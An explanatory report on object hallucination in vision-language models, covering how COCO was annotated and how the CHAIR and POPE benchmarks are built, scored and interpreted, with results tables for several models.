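# Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models and the POPE Benchmark Built on COCO Annotations

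## Vision-language models, absent objects and the COCO annotations

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Object hallucination is an error in which the model states or implies that an object is in an image when it is not. The best-known test for this error is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). POPE asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answers come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which paid workers outlined and named objects from 80 categories about a decade ago. A POPE score therefore measures agreement between a model's answers and these annotations, either of which can be wrong.

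### How a VLM turns a picture into words

Most VLMs have three parts. The first is a vision encoder, a network already trained on images, which divides the picture into small patches and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A connector, usually a small network, then converts those vectors into the kind of vector that the third part, a language model, uses for words. The language model reads the converted patches together with the question and writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole process in one line, given here with simplified symbols:

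p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer. E is the encoder, P the connector and f the language model; emb looks up the vectors for the words of the question, and the semicolon joins the two sequences end to end. The patch vectors go into the language model's context like the vector of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the Qwen 2.5 VL models.

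When someone asks whether an image contains a chair, the language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, including "yes" and "no", without any component having to look up "chair" in a list of objects. Those probabilities depend on the image, the wording of the question, and what the model learned from text about which things tend to go together.

That second influence can be large. Lee and colleagues joined a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion through a connector of 50 million, and trained only the connector. On MMMU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions about images, the system scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them. Guessing would have given 12.2%. MMMU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, so the figures don't carry over to questions about whether an image contains a chair, but they show how many questions about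 images a language model can answer without seeing them.

Training recipes differ between models. According to Li and colleagues, developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, align them on pairs of images and texts until the model can write a caption, and then fine-tune on instructions about images. For the Qwen3-VL models, Qwen (2025) first trained the connector alone, then trained the encoder, connector and language model together. The connector merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token, which shortens the sequence.

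Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, report that most current models still have a visual encoder, while some recent ones feed lightly processed image patches straight to the language model, which has to learn vision from raw pixels. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes both designs in one family. The 12-billion-parameter model processes patches of 48 by 48 pixels with a single matrix multiplication, while the other models keep a separate encoder. A test like POPE works with either design because it needs only the image, the question and the answer.

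### What counts as an object hallucination

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example, in which a captioning model described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", although the photograph contained no bench. In POPE, Li and colleagues also considered only errors about whether an object is present, and left errors about the number, attributes and positions of objects for future work.

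Those other errors presuppose that the object is there. *GLSim* (2025) gives the examples of calling a blue car red, which is an attribute error, and putting a cat on the table when it is underneath, which is a relation error. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a wrong count, two cars where there is one. A model may also mention a red sofa in a room with no sofa. Under the rules of *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks hallucinations word by word, this is a single object hallucination, and the color is not a further mistake.

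Papers define object hallucination differently, which matters when comparing their hallucination rates. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) includes the number and location of objects under "object-level" hallucination, whereas *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) treats quantity as an attribute. *DO-Bench* (2026) also counts denying that a plainly visible object is present. In the narrow sense used here, such a denial is an error but not a hallucination.

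The narrow sense is useful in practice because it separates existence questions from others that models answer much less accurately. In the tests of *Before the Token Commits* (2026), accuracy on object existence reached 90%, but every model did far worse on counting and relations, with MMaDA-Base falling to 56%. A good score on existence questions is therefore weak evidence that a model describes pictures accurately in general.

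### How people annotated COCO

For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted photographs of ordinary cluttered scenes, with objects half hidden or off to one side. They took most of them from Flickr. A search for "dog" tends to return large, centered dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which returned messier pictures with many other objects.

The researchers began by choosing the categories. They combined those of PASCAL VOC, an older dataset, with frequent words for visible things, and asked several children aged four to eight to name every object they could see indoors and outdoors. This gave 272 candidates, and the researchers rated each from 1 to 5 for how common, useful and distinct it was. They tried to balance broad groups such as animals and furniture, removed categories for which 5,000 instances would be hard to find, and left out "stuff" with no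 clear boundary, like sky or grass. They ended with 91 categories.

COCO's 2014 release has no outlines for 11 of its 91 object categories, which leaves 80. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were left out because they were too numerous. Mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were ambiguous and hard to label, plates and desks were too easily confused with bowls and dining tables, and blenders and hair brushes were too rare. Several of these objects are very common in photographs, but COCO's outlines don't record any of them.

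Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, then annotated the images in three stages.

1. Which categories occur? Asking 91 separate questions about every image would have cost too much, so a worker went through 11 broad groups. Someone who saw no animals could skip dogs, cats and the rest at once. Someone who did see an animal dragged an icon for each category onto one example of it. Eight workers labelled each image, and a category went forward if even one of them had marked it.
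2. Where is each instance? For every category found, workers placed a cross on each instance, up to ten per worker. They began from the example already marked and had a magnifying tool for small objects. Again eight people worked on each image.
3. What is its outline? One worker traced each object, after passing a training task that only about one in three passed. Three to five others judged the tracing, and a rejected object went back into the queue. A worker at this stage could also report that the supposed object was not there, which removed false marks from the first stage.

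An instance annotation is an outline with its category name. When an image contained many instances of a category, such as a dense crowd or a truckload of bananas, workers outlined the first 10 to 15 and painted over the rest as one region marked "crowd". Evaluations of object detectors ignore these regions. The regions also don't affect whether a category counts as present, because the individual outlines already show that it is.

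Lin and colleagues report that the workers found an average of 3.5 categories and 7.7 instances per image. They compared the workers with seven experts, all co-authors of the paper, and took the experts' majority vote as the truth. The combined marks of eight workers had higher recall (they covered more of what was there) than any single expert's. The researchers used the rise in recall as they added workers to estimate that eight people find over 99% of the categories that survive the later checks.

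They also calculate that if each worker has at least an even chance of marking an unambiguous object, the chance that all eight miss it is at most 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the even chance and that the eight workers miss things independently. If a cup sticks out behind a bowl and a hurried worker notices it one time in ten, eight such workers all miss it with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. The 99% estimate has a related weakness, because the researchers read it from a curve that is hardly affected by objects hardly anyone notices. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had the 5,000 images of one COCO validation set annotated afresh, and the number of marked objects rose by 40%. However, marking a fifth chair in a room with four labelled ones does not change whether the room contains a chair.

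### From outlines to absent objects

Removing the outlines and counts from COCO's instance annotations leaves the names of the objects present in each image. The code that Li, Du and colleagues (2023) released with POPE stores each image as a list of these names. One photograph is stored as "person" and "baseball bat", another as "bowl", "spoon" and "carrot".

The absent categories are the rest of the 80. For the first photograph, there are 78, including baseball glove and sports ball. This step assumes that a category with no label in an image is absent from the image. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) write in *RePOPE* that all 80 classes were exhaustively annotated, so objects without an annotation "can be assumed to be not present in the image", though their own recheck found exceptions. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) also describe COCO as exhaustive in *LVIS*, "ignoring annotation errors".

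Treating an unmarked object as absent is a reasonable default. Eight people had the chance to mark a glove in that photograph, and either none did or a later worker rejected the mark. But a missing label is weaker evidence than an explicit "no", and COCO's workers never had to confirm, category by category, that an object was absent. If everyone overlooked a glove at the edge of the frame, POPE counts a model's correct "yes" as a hallucination.

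LVIS records absence more strictly than COCO. It covers many of the same photographs but has more than 1,000 categories, too many to check in every image. For each category, Gupta and colleagues keep one set of images in which annotators confirmed the category and another in which they verified that it does not appear. An image in neither set is "unknown" for that category, and the evaluation skips it. COCO has no "unknown" status for its 80 categories, but every category outside the 80 is unknown, so a missing "hat" label is not evidence that an image contains no hats.

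### Scoring yes-or-no answers

Once every category counts as present or absent, an answer has four possible outcomes. A question is positive if its answer according to the labels is "yes" and negative if it is "no".

- True positive (TP): "yes" to a positive question.
- False negative (FN): "no" to a positive question, so the model missed the object.
- False positive (FP): "yes" to a negative question. POPE counts this as a hallucination.
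- True negative (TN): "no" to a negative question.

All the usual scores are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all questions.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of "yes" answers that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positive questions answered "yes".
- True negative rate = TN / (TN + FP), the share of negative questions answered "no".
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two. This is POPE's main score.
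- Yes rate = (TP + FP) / all questions.

Li and colleagues more loosely describe precision as the share of "yes" questions answered correctly and recall as the share of "no" questions answered correctly, but their published numbers follow the standard formulas above.

Suppose three invented models each answer 100 questions, 50 positive and 50 negative.

| Model | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | True negative rate | F1 | Yes rate |
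|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 80% | 75% | 90% | 70% | 81.8% | 60% |
| Cautious | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 80% | 87.5% | 70% | 90% | 77.8% | 40% |
| Always "yes" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | 100% |

The eager model is right in 45 of its 60 "yes" answers, so its precision is 75%. It finds 45 of the 50 objects present, so its recall is 90%. Its F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65, or 81.8%.

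The cautious model makes 20 mistakes, the same number as the eager model, and has the same accuracy. It hallucinates 5 times, compared with 15 for the eager model, but its F1 is four points lower. F1 can be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which leaves out true negatives, so a model gets no direct credit for correctly saying that something is absent. If two models make the same number of errors on the same questions, the one that says "yes" more often has more true positives and therefore a higher F1. This is awkward for the main score of a hallucination test, because a model that ignores the image and always says "yes" still gets an F1 of 66.7%.

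The yes rate helps to reveal bias towards one answer. When half the questions have the correct answer "yes", a model that gets everything right has a yes rate of 50%, and a rate far from that is a sign of bias. A rate of 50% is little evidence of accuracy by itself, since answering by coin flip would also give about 50%.

Precision also depends on the ratio of positive to negative questions, whereas recall and the true negative rate are each calculated from only one kind. If the eager model were asked 10 positive and 90 negative questions and had the same error rates as before, it would have 9 true positives and 27 false positives, and its precision would drop from 75% to 25%.

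## CHAIR: counting absent objects in captions

Before POPE, researchers looked for object hallucinations in captions. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), the first widely used measure. The usual scores at the time compared a model's caption with human-written captions of the same image, so a caption could score well by matching most of the human wording while naming an object that wasn't there. CHAIR instead checks the objects in the caption against a list of objects in the image.

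### From a caption to two rates

CHAIR covers only COCO's 80 categories and works by fixed rules. The code that Rohrbach and colleagues released processes each caption in four steps.

1. The program puts the caption in lower case, splits it into words and makes plurals singular.
2. It treats certain pairs of words as one, so that a "hot dog" does not count as a dog. It also shortens "baby bird" to "bird" and "passenger jet" to "jet", because "baby" and "passenger" would otherwise count as people.
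3. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms. "Player", "bride" and "villager" all become "person", and "puppy" becomes "dog". Words that are not on the list drop out.
4. It compares the remaining objects with the image's object list. Any object missing from that list counts as hallucinated.

Two rates follow from the counts:

- CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

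The "i" in CHAIRi stands for "instance" and the "s" in CHAIRs for "sentence", but the code treats a whole caption as one sentence. From here on, this report uses the plainer names "object rate" for CHAIRi and "caption rate" for CHAIRs. The object rate counts every mention of an object, including repeats.

The model Neural Baby Talk wrote the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." The program turns "woman" into "person", treats "cell phone" as one object and keeps "bench". The image's list includes a person and a cell phone but no bench, so one of the three mentions is hallucinated and the caption's object rate is 33%. Another model, TopDown, wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which has two mentions, both correct. Across these two captions, one of five mentions is hallucinated, so the object rate is 20%. One of the two captions contains a hallucination,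 so the caption rate is 50%.

CIDEr, a standard score for similarity to human captions, gave the caption with the bench 0.87 and the correct one 0.54.

### Why CHAIR combines outlines with human captions

The image's object list combines COCO's instance annotations with objects mentioned in the captions that people wrote for the image. COCO has at least five of these captions per image, and the program converts them into categories by the same steps it uses for the model's caption.

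Rohrbach and colleagues use the category "dining table" to explain why CHAIR needs both the object outlines and the human captions. COCO's workers outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, and people call all of these "table". CHAIR's synonym list turns "table" into "dining table", so with the outlines alone, CHAIR would count a hallucination when a model correctly called a coffee table a "table". If one of the human captions also says "table", CHAIR adds "dining table" to the image's list of objects and counts the model's mention as correct.

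Human captions alone would fail for a different reason, since people rarely mention everything in a picture. A model that named a real cup in the background would be marked wrong whenever the human writers had left it out. Using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, which the researchers judged to be incorrect.

Adding a second source can only lengthen the list of present objects, so the rate could only stay the same or fall. The fall alone doesn't prove that the combined list is more accurate, although the table example is good evidence that it is. Combining the sources can also hide errors. If a human caption describes an orange shirt, the program adds the fruit to the image's list, so it doesn't count a hallucination when a model invents an orange.

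### What the 2018 captioning models got wrong

The models Rohrbach and colleagues tested were much smaller than today's VLMs and wrote single sentences of about nine words. On the main COCO test set, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions named an absent object, depending on the model. Neural Baby Talk, which builds its sentences around an object detector's output, had the lowest rate.

Many developers trained captioning models in two stages. A model first learned to predict the words of human captions. In the second stage, called self-critical training, it wrote its own captions and was rewarded for high CIDEr scores. The table shows five models before and after the second stage.

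| Model | CIDEr before | Caption rate before | CIDEr after | Caption rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |

CIDEr rose for all five models, but three of them also hallucinated in more captions. TopDown had the largest increase on both measures. "Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" suggests that CIDEr may penalize a wrong object too lightly, so a model can raise its score by adding likely words. Rewarding another model for captions that a second network could not tell from human ones cut the share of captions with hallucinated objects from 10.7% to 8.2%, but CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3.

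*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with larger models trained on millions of images and texts. About 10% of captions still contained a hallucinated object. Training VinVL Base on CIDEr raised the rate from 10.0% to 10.9% on COCO, and from 21.2% to 32.1% on images with unfamiliar kinds of objects. The strongest model, OFA Large, improved slightly on COCO but got worse on the unfamiliar images.

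To see whether CHAIR measures something people care about, Rohrbach and colleagues asked workers to rate captions of 500 images from 1 to 5. CIDEr's correlation with the ratings was 0.282. Adding one minus CHAIR's caption rate to the CIDEr score raised the correlation modestly, to 0.321.

All but one of the 2018 models hallucinated dining tables more than any other object, often after the words "sitting" or "top". This is consistent with the models completing familiar phrases such as "sitting at a table". The synonym list may also have contributed. It treats every table and desk as a dining table, so a real side table that no human caption mentioned would be counted as a hallucination.

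### Did the mistake come from the image or the words?

A captioning model might name an absent fork because something in the picture looks like a fork, or because "fork" often follows "a plate of food with broccoli and a". The second cause is a language prior, a tendency learned from text to predict certain words after others. Rohrbach and colleagues built two tests to estimate how much each cause contributes to these errors.

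Image consistency is the average probability that a classifier gives to the hallucinated objects. The classifier is trained to predict the COCO objects in a picture from the picture alone, using the same visual features as the captioning models. A high average means that a model working only from the image would tend to make the same mistakes.

"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" measures language consistency with a small language model trained on COCO captions to predict each word from the words before it, without the image. If the hallucinated word has rank R among the model's predictions, its score is 1/R, so a word in first place scores 1 and a word in tenth place scores 0.1. For a set of captions, the released code averages the ranks and takes the reciprocal. Two hallucinated words with ranks 1 and 9 have an average rank of 5, so the score is 0.2.

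In the broccoli example, the classifier predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model predicted "fork", "spoon" and "bowl" for the last word, so the caption's hallucinated fork was more consistent with the language model than with the classifier.

"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" applies both tests to TopDown and four reduced versions of it. TopDown receives separate features for different regions of the image and uses attention to weight those regions when generating each word. Replacing attention with a plain average raised the caption rate from 10.8% to 14.2%. These runs used a simpler method of choosing words than the main results, so TopDown starts at 10.8% instead of 8.4%. Replacing the regional features with a single summary of the whole image raised the rate to 25.7%.

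The versions that hallucinated more made errors that the language model would predict, while the errors of those that hallucinated less agreed better with the image classifier. This is fairly good evidence for the language-prior explanation because the researchers changed the models' access to the image and saw the errors change, although they tested only versions of a single captioning model this way. The FC model's errors shifted similarly during training, following the language model early on and the image classifier later.

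A simpler version of the test works on current VLMs. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM its own caption again, but replaced the photograph with a blank gray image. If the VLM still predicted the hallucinated word, they classified the error as language-based. The other errors depended on the image in some way, though language may have contributed to them too.

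### Five VLMs and two ways of asking

In their 2023 POPE paper, Li and colleagues also applied CHAIR to five VLMs on 2,000 COCO images. They used two requests with almost the same meaning, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". Length in the table is the average caption length.

| Model | Object rate, short caption | Caption rate, short caption | Length, short caption | Object rate, brief description | Caption rate, brief description | Length, brief description |
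|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8% | 25.4% | 35.8 | 30.2% | 76.8% | 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 10.5% | 32.7% | 64.3 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1% | 15.0% | 11.6 | 18.2% | 36.2% | 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7% | 9.5% | 24.7 | 9.2% | 31.5% | 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6% | 3.7% | 8.5 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 7.5 |

LLaVA's caption rate nearly doubled, from 32.7% to 62.7%, even though the model and images were the same. LLaVA had the highest caption rate with the first request, but mPLUG-Owl had the highest with the second. LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT also swapped places on the object rate, but this means little because they were less than one point apart both times. InstructBLIP had the lowest rates throughout, and MiniGPT-4 had the second lowest.

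Li and colleagues also tried four prompt wordings on LLaVA alone. Its object rate ranged from 10.5% for "Generate a short caption of the image" to 18.8% for "Provide a brief description of the image". Their second objection was that CHAIR's handwritten rules for finding objects were not adapted to the way VLMs write and could misclassify words. POPE avoids both problems by asking about one object at a time.

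### Why longer captions score worse

Much of the difference between the two requests comes from caption length. Every model except InstructBLIP wrote longer captions and had higher rates for the second request.

The caption rate would rise with length even if a model were equally reliable about every object. Suppose each mention has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A caption with n mentions then has a 1 − 0.95ⁿ chance of containing at least one hallucination, which is about 10% for two mentions and 40% for ten. The object rate would stay at 5% in both cases, so the greater number of mentions alone can't explain why the object rates in the table rose too.

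The CHAIR scores rose because object mentions late in a caption are wrong more often. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) shows this with a cleaner comparison than a change of wording, changing only the maximum number of tokens and keeping the model (LLaVA-1.5-7B), the request and the 400 images the same.

| Token limit | Average words | Object rate | Caption rate |
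|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 10.7% | 28.0% |
| 80 | 60.8 | 13.8% | 36.5% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 17.9% | 51.3% |

The model always chose the most probable next token, so a higher limit should only add text to the end of a caption. The extra hallucinations must then be in the added text.

A word's position in a caption is a surprisingly good predictor of hallucination. Chen and colleagues used position alone to guess which object words in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions were hallucinated. In a random pair of one hallucinated and one correct word, the hallucinated word came later about 83% of the time. The best of seven detection methods that use the model's internal signals or output probabilities did no better.

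One possible reason is that objects already in the caption lead the model to add others that usually go with them. Rohrbach and colleagues saw something like this in 2018, when a hallucinated dog led a model to hallucinate a frisbee. Another possible reason is that VLMs describe large, obvious objects first and leave the small ones, which are harder to recognize, until the end. When Chen and colleagues asked for the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations appeared much earlier in the captions. This supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

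In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious relation between average caption length and hallucination, but their models all wrote short sentences, so length varied little. The VLMs of 2023 had average caption lengths ranging from 7.5 to 116.2.

InstructBLIP had an excellent result in the 2023 test, but its captions were so short that they gave it few chances to go wrong. When Chen and colleagues asked a smaller version of the model to describe images in detail, about 26% of the objects it named were hallucinated, counting only the first mention of each. The model size and counting method differ from the 2023 test, but the tenfold gap suggests that InstructBLIP's earlier result came more from brevity than from accuracy. Length does not explain everything, since MiniGPT-4 wrote longer descriptions than LLaVA in the 2023 test and had half the caption rate.

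### How researchers use CHAIR now

In 2025 and 2026, papers that propose ways to reduce hallucination commonly use CHAIR alongside POPE. The usual test asks for a detailed description of each of several hundred COCO images. *See Only When Needed* (2026) used 500 images and the request "Please describe this image in detail". *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) used a slightly different request and allowed 512 new tokens. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) reused 500 images from an earlier paper to make its results comparable, and added a score that combines precision with recall.

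A limit of 512 tokens is too high to do much to reduce the effects of length, though *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) describes it as a way to do so. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports caption rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B of 22.4% with a limit of 64 tokens, 49.4% with 128, 50.0% with 256 and 55.4% with 512. Most of the increase happens below 128 tokens, and a 512-token limit still allows one method to produce 30 words and another 90.

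A model can improve its CHAIR scores by saying less, because CHAIR doesn't penalize leaving objects out. A caption that names no objects gets a perfect score. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge this in their results. Their method changed 32 of LLaVA's attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object from 37.0% to 23.0%. Average length also fell, from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and recall of the objects in the image fell from 0.78 to 0.70. With both versions limited to 64 tokens, the method still reduced the share from 28.0% to 21.5%, but its captions remained much shorter. Some of the improvement may be real, but a CHAIR score without length and recall can't show how much.

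Small differences between rates may also be due to chance. For the baseline rate of 28.0%, measured on 400 images, Sandhu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 23.8% to 32.3%. For their main result, they tested both methods on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise.

Chen and colleagues used CHAIR to label individual words as hallucinated or correct so that they could test detection methods. They had to exclude "orange" because the program kept counting the color as the fruit. The synonym list can cause similar errors with other words because it counts "notebook" as a laptop and "container" as a bowl.

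CHAIR cannot count a word outside its list as a hallucination, so a VLM's score does not change if it invents a hat, a mirror or a window. Dai and colleagues extended the method to 139 categories for images from another collection, but they still needed a fixed list. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) removed that restriction with ALOHa, which uses a language model to pick out the objects in a caption and a similarity score to compare them with reference objects.

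## POPE: yes-or-no questions built from COCO labels

CHAIR checks the objects a model mentions in a caption. With POPE, researchers choose the objects beforehand, so the score depends on that choice. Almost any model can correctly answer that a kitchen contains no sheep, but it is harder to detect that there is no fork next to a plate. Li and colleagues therefore built three sets of questions about the same photographs, varying only the absent objects.

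### Six questions for each photograph

Li and colleagues randomly selected 500 photographs from COCO's validation images, which developers set aside for testing. They used only photographs with more than three labelled objects, so POPE's photographs contain more labelled objects, on average, than COCO images as a whole.

In each set, every photograph gets six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three ask about objects listed in the photograph's labels, and three about objects that aren't listed. Each set has 3,000 questions, half positive and half negative, for a total of 9,000 across the three sets. Far fewer are distinct, because all three sets use the same 1,500 positive questions.

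Li and colleagues explain in the notes to their code that they followed CHAIR's program and collected objects from both COCO's outlines and its human captions. Using both sources makes the negative questions somewhat less likely to name an object that is actually in the photograph, but the positive questions can inherit mistakes from the captions. For one photograph, POPE has positive questions about both a teddy bear and a bear, probably because someone called the toy a "bear" in a caption and the program added the animal to the list.

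Scoring also requires converting each answer to "yes" or "no". EvalScope's *POPE*, a guide to running the test with a software toolkit, gives the expected output as YES or NO, but a VLM can write anything. One common scoring script searches the first sentence of an answer for the words "no" and "not", and records a "yes" if it finds neither. "There is no chair" counts as "no", but "There isn't a chair" and "I cannot tell" both count as "yes". Li and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes answer without an explicit "yes" or "no", which can make scores inaccurate. With a script like this one, such answers mostly raise the yes rate.

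### Three rules for choosing absent objects

The sets share the same positive questions and differ only in how the program picks three absent objects for each photograph.

- Random: any three of the categories that are absent from the photograph.
- Popular: the three most frequent objects in the collection that are absent from the photograph.
- Adversarial: three absent objects that often appear in other photographs together with the objects in this one.

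One of the 500 photographs shows a baseball game. In all three sets, its positive questions are about a baseball glove, a person and a baseball bat. The negative questions are as follows.

| Set | Objects in the negative questions |
|---|---|
| Random | suitcase, sheep, dining table |
| Popular | dining table, car, chair |
| Adversarial | sports ball, car, bench |

A model could reject the sheep and the suitcase just by recognizing a baseball game. A car or a chair could be in the background of almost any photograph, so the model has to check the image more closely. The ball is the most difficult because it belongs in the scene, and a model that relies on what usually appears with a glove and a bat will say "yes". Human annotators would also overlook the ball most easily, so its label is more likely to be wrong than the sheep's.

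The popular rule produces little variety. The same few objects are always at the top of the frequency list, and the program moves further down only when one of them is in the photograph. In the first 19 photographs of the released questions, 45 of the 57 popular negative questions ask about a dining table, a car or a chair. A model's score on this set therefore depends heavily on how it handles these three objects. A model that treats every desk and side table as a dining table, for example, will lose points in many photographs.

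### How the program ranks an object's companions

Under the adversarial rule, the program ranks all objects by how often they occur together with the objects in the image, then takes the top three that are absent. The paper describes this rule in one sentence, which is ambiguous for a photograph with several objects. The program could add up the counts for all the objects in the photograph and make one ranking, or it could make a separate ranking for each object.

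The released questions are consistent with a separate ranking for each object. Each negative question asks about an object that often appears with the one named in the positive question just before it. In the baseball photograph, the question about the glove is followed by one about a sports ball, the person by a car, and the bat by a bench. In other photographs, a bicycle is followed by a motorcycle, a potted plant by a vase, and a remote by a TV.

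The clearest evidence comes from the questions about people. Of the first 19 photographs, 16 have a positive question about a person. The next question is about a car in 11 of them and a dining table in the other five. In each of those five, the photograph contains a car or the program has just generated a question about one. A fixed list of companions for "person", with "car" first and "dining table" second, would produce this pattern.

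Which reading is right affects how hard the set is. People appear in so many photographs that "person" would dominate a summed ranking. Most photographs with people would then get questions about cars, tables and chairs, much like those in the popular set. With separate rankings, the glove can lead to a question about the ball. Even so, the adversarial and popular sets overlap a lot. In the same 19 photographs, 26 of the 57 adversarial negative questions also appear in the popular set for the same photograph. Averaging the scores of the three sets therefore counts many answers twice.

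For the popular rule, the paper refers to frequency in the whole image dataset, while the notes to the code refer to frequencies "in the selected images". The choice hardly matters for chairs and cars, which are common in any large sample of COCO, but it could matter for rare objects. If only a few of the selected photographs show a hot dog, those few determine which objects are treated as usually appearing with it. The results can look odd. In the first 19 photographs, both a bird and a hot dog lead to a question about a handbag, which few people would expect to see with either.

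None of the three rules uses the photograph itself. If a dark coat on a sofa looks like a sleeping dog, POPE includes a question about a dog only if one of the rules happens to select it, so the benchmark catches mistakes about lookalikes only by chance. *What Makes “Good” Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) criticizes POPE on this point and reports that the benchmark has become less effective as models have improved. The criticism is fair, but POPE can still show that a model is prone to report absent objects that are common or that often appear with the objects in the photograph.

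### Do models really hallucinate common objects?

The popular and adversarial rules are based on an analysis of captions. Li and colleagues noticed that most of the training instructions for these VLMs came from COCO images. They suspected that this had biased the models toward COCO's most frequent objects and toward objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, such as a keyboard when the picture shows a laptop.

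To check this, they counted the absent objects in the captions of four VLMs and calculated a hit ratio. For a single image, this is the share of hallucinated objects that belong to a list of the k most frequent ones. The final figure is the average over n images:

HR@k = (1/n) × Σ (hallucinated objects in the top k / all hallucinated objects)

The hit ratio gives every image the same weight, however many mistakes its caption contains. Suppose a model invents a chair, a cup and a toaster in one image, and only the chair and cup are in the top ten. The ratio for that image is 2/3. In a second image, the model invents only a car, which is also in the top ten, so the ratio is 1. The average is 0.83, whereas pooling the objects from both images would give 3/4, or 0.75.

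The same calculation can be done with a list of the objects that most often appear with one chosen object. Li and colleagues did this for dining tables, chairs and cars.

| Model | In COCO's top 10 | In COCO's top 30 | In the top 10 companions of "dining table" | In the top 10 companions of "chair" | In the top 10 companions of "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 54.6% | 75.3% | 66.1% | 59.3% | 75.9% |
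| LLaVA | 46.2% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 52.1% | 68.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 41.5% | 67.4% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 60.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 46.1% | 72.1% | 56.0% | 57.0% | 64.4% |

About half of the hallucinated objects were among COCO's ten most frequent, and more than half were among the ten that most often appear alongside a given object. If the mistakes had been spread evenly over the 80 categories, any ten categories would have accounted for 12.5% of them. The actual shares are three to six times as high, so the models clearly hallucinated common objects disproportionately often.

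It is less clear that co-occurrence has an effect separate from frequency. Dining tables, chairs and cars are very common, and so are the things that usually appear near them, so an object such as a cup could be on both lists. The co-occurrence figures are higher than the general ones, which is some evidence for a separate effect, but Li and colleagues didn't compare equally frequent objects that differ only in which objects they appear with.

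The training-data explanation is also only a hypothesis, because nobody retrained a model on different images to see whether its hallucinations changed. Chairs are common in COCO because they are common in homes and offices, so a model trained on other everyday photographs would probably be biased toward predicting them too. That bias can even be useful, since "chair" is the better guess in most rooms when a blurry shape might be a chair or a toaster.

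None of this matters much for designing a test, because Li and colleagues needed objects that models were likely to say were present when they weren't, and the hit ratios were a good way to find some.

### The first results

Li and colleagues gave the three sets of questions to the same five VLMs they had tested with CHAIR. The table gives each model's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, and its true negative rate (TNR), the share of questions about absent objects that it correctly answered "no". The paper doesn't list the TNR, but it can be calculated from the accuracy and recall, which the paper does list. With equal numbers of positive and negative questions, the TNR is twice the accuracy minus the recall.

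| Model | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | TNR, random | TNR, popular | TNR, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 89.29 | 83.45 | 78.45 | 83.5% | 68.8% | 55.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.86 | 72.21 | 71.37 | 73.0% | 54.2% | 49.9% |
| LLaVA | 68.65 | 67.72 | 66.98 | 9.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
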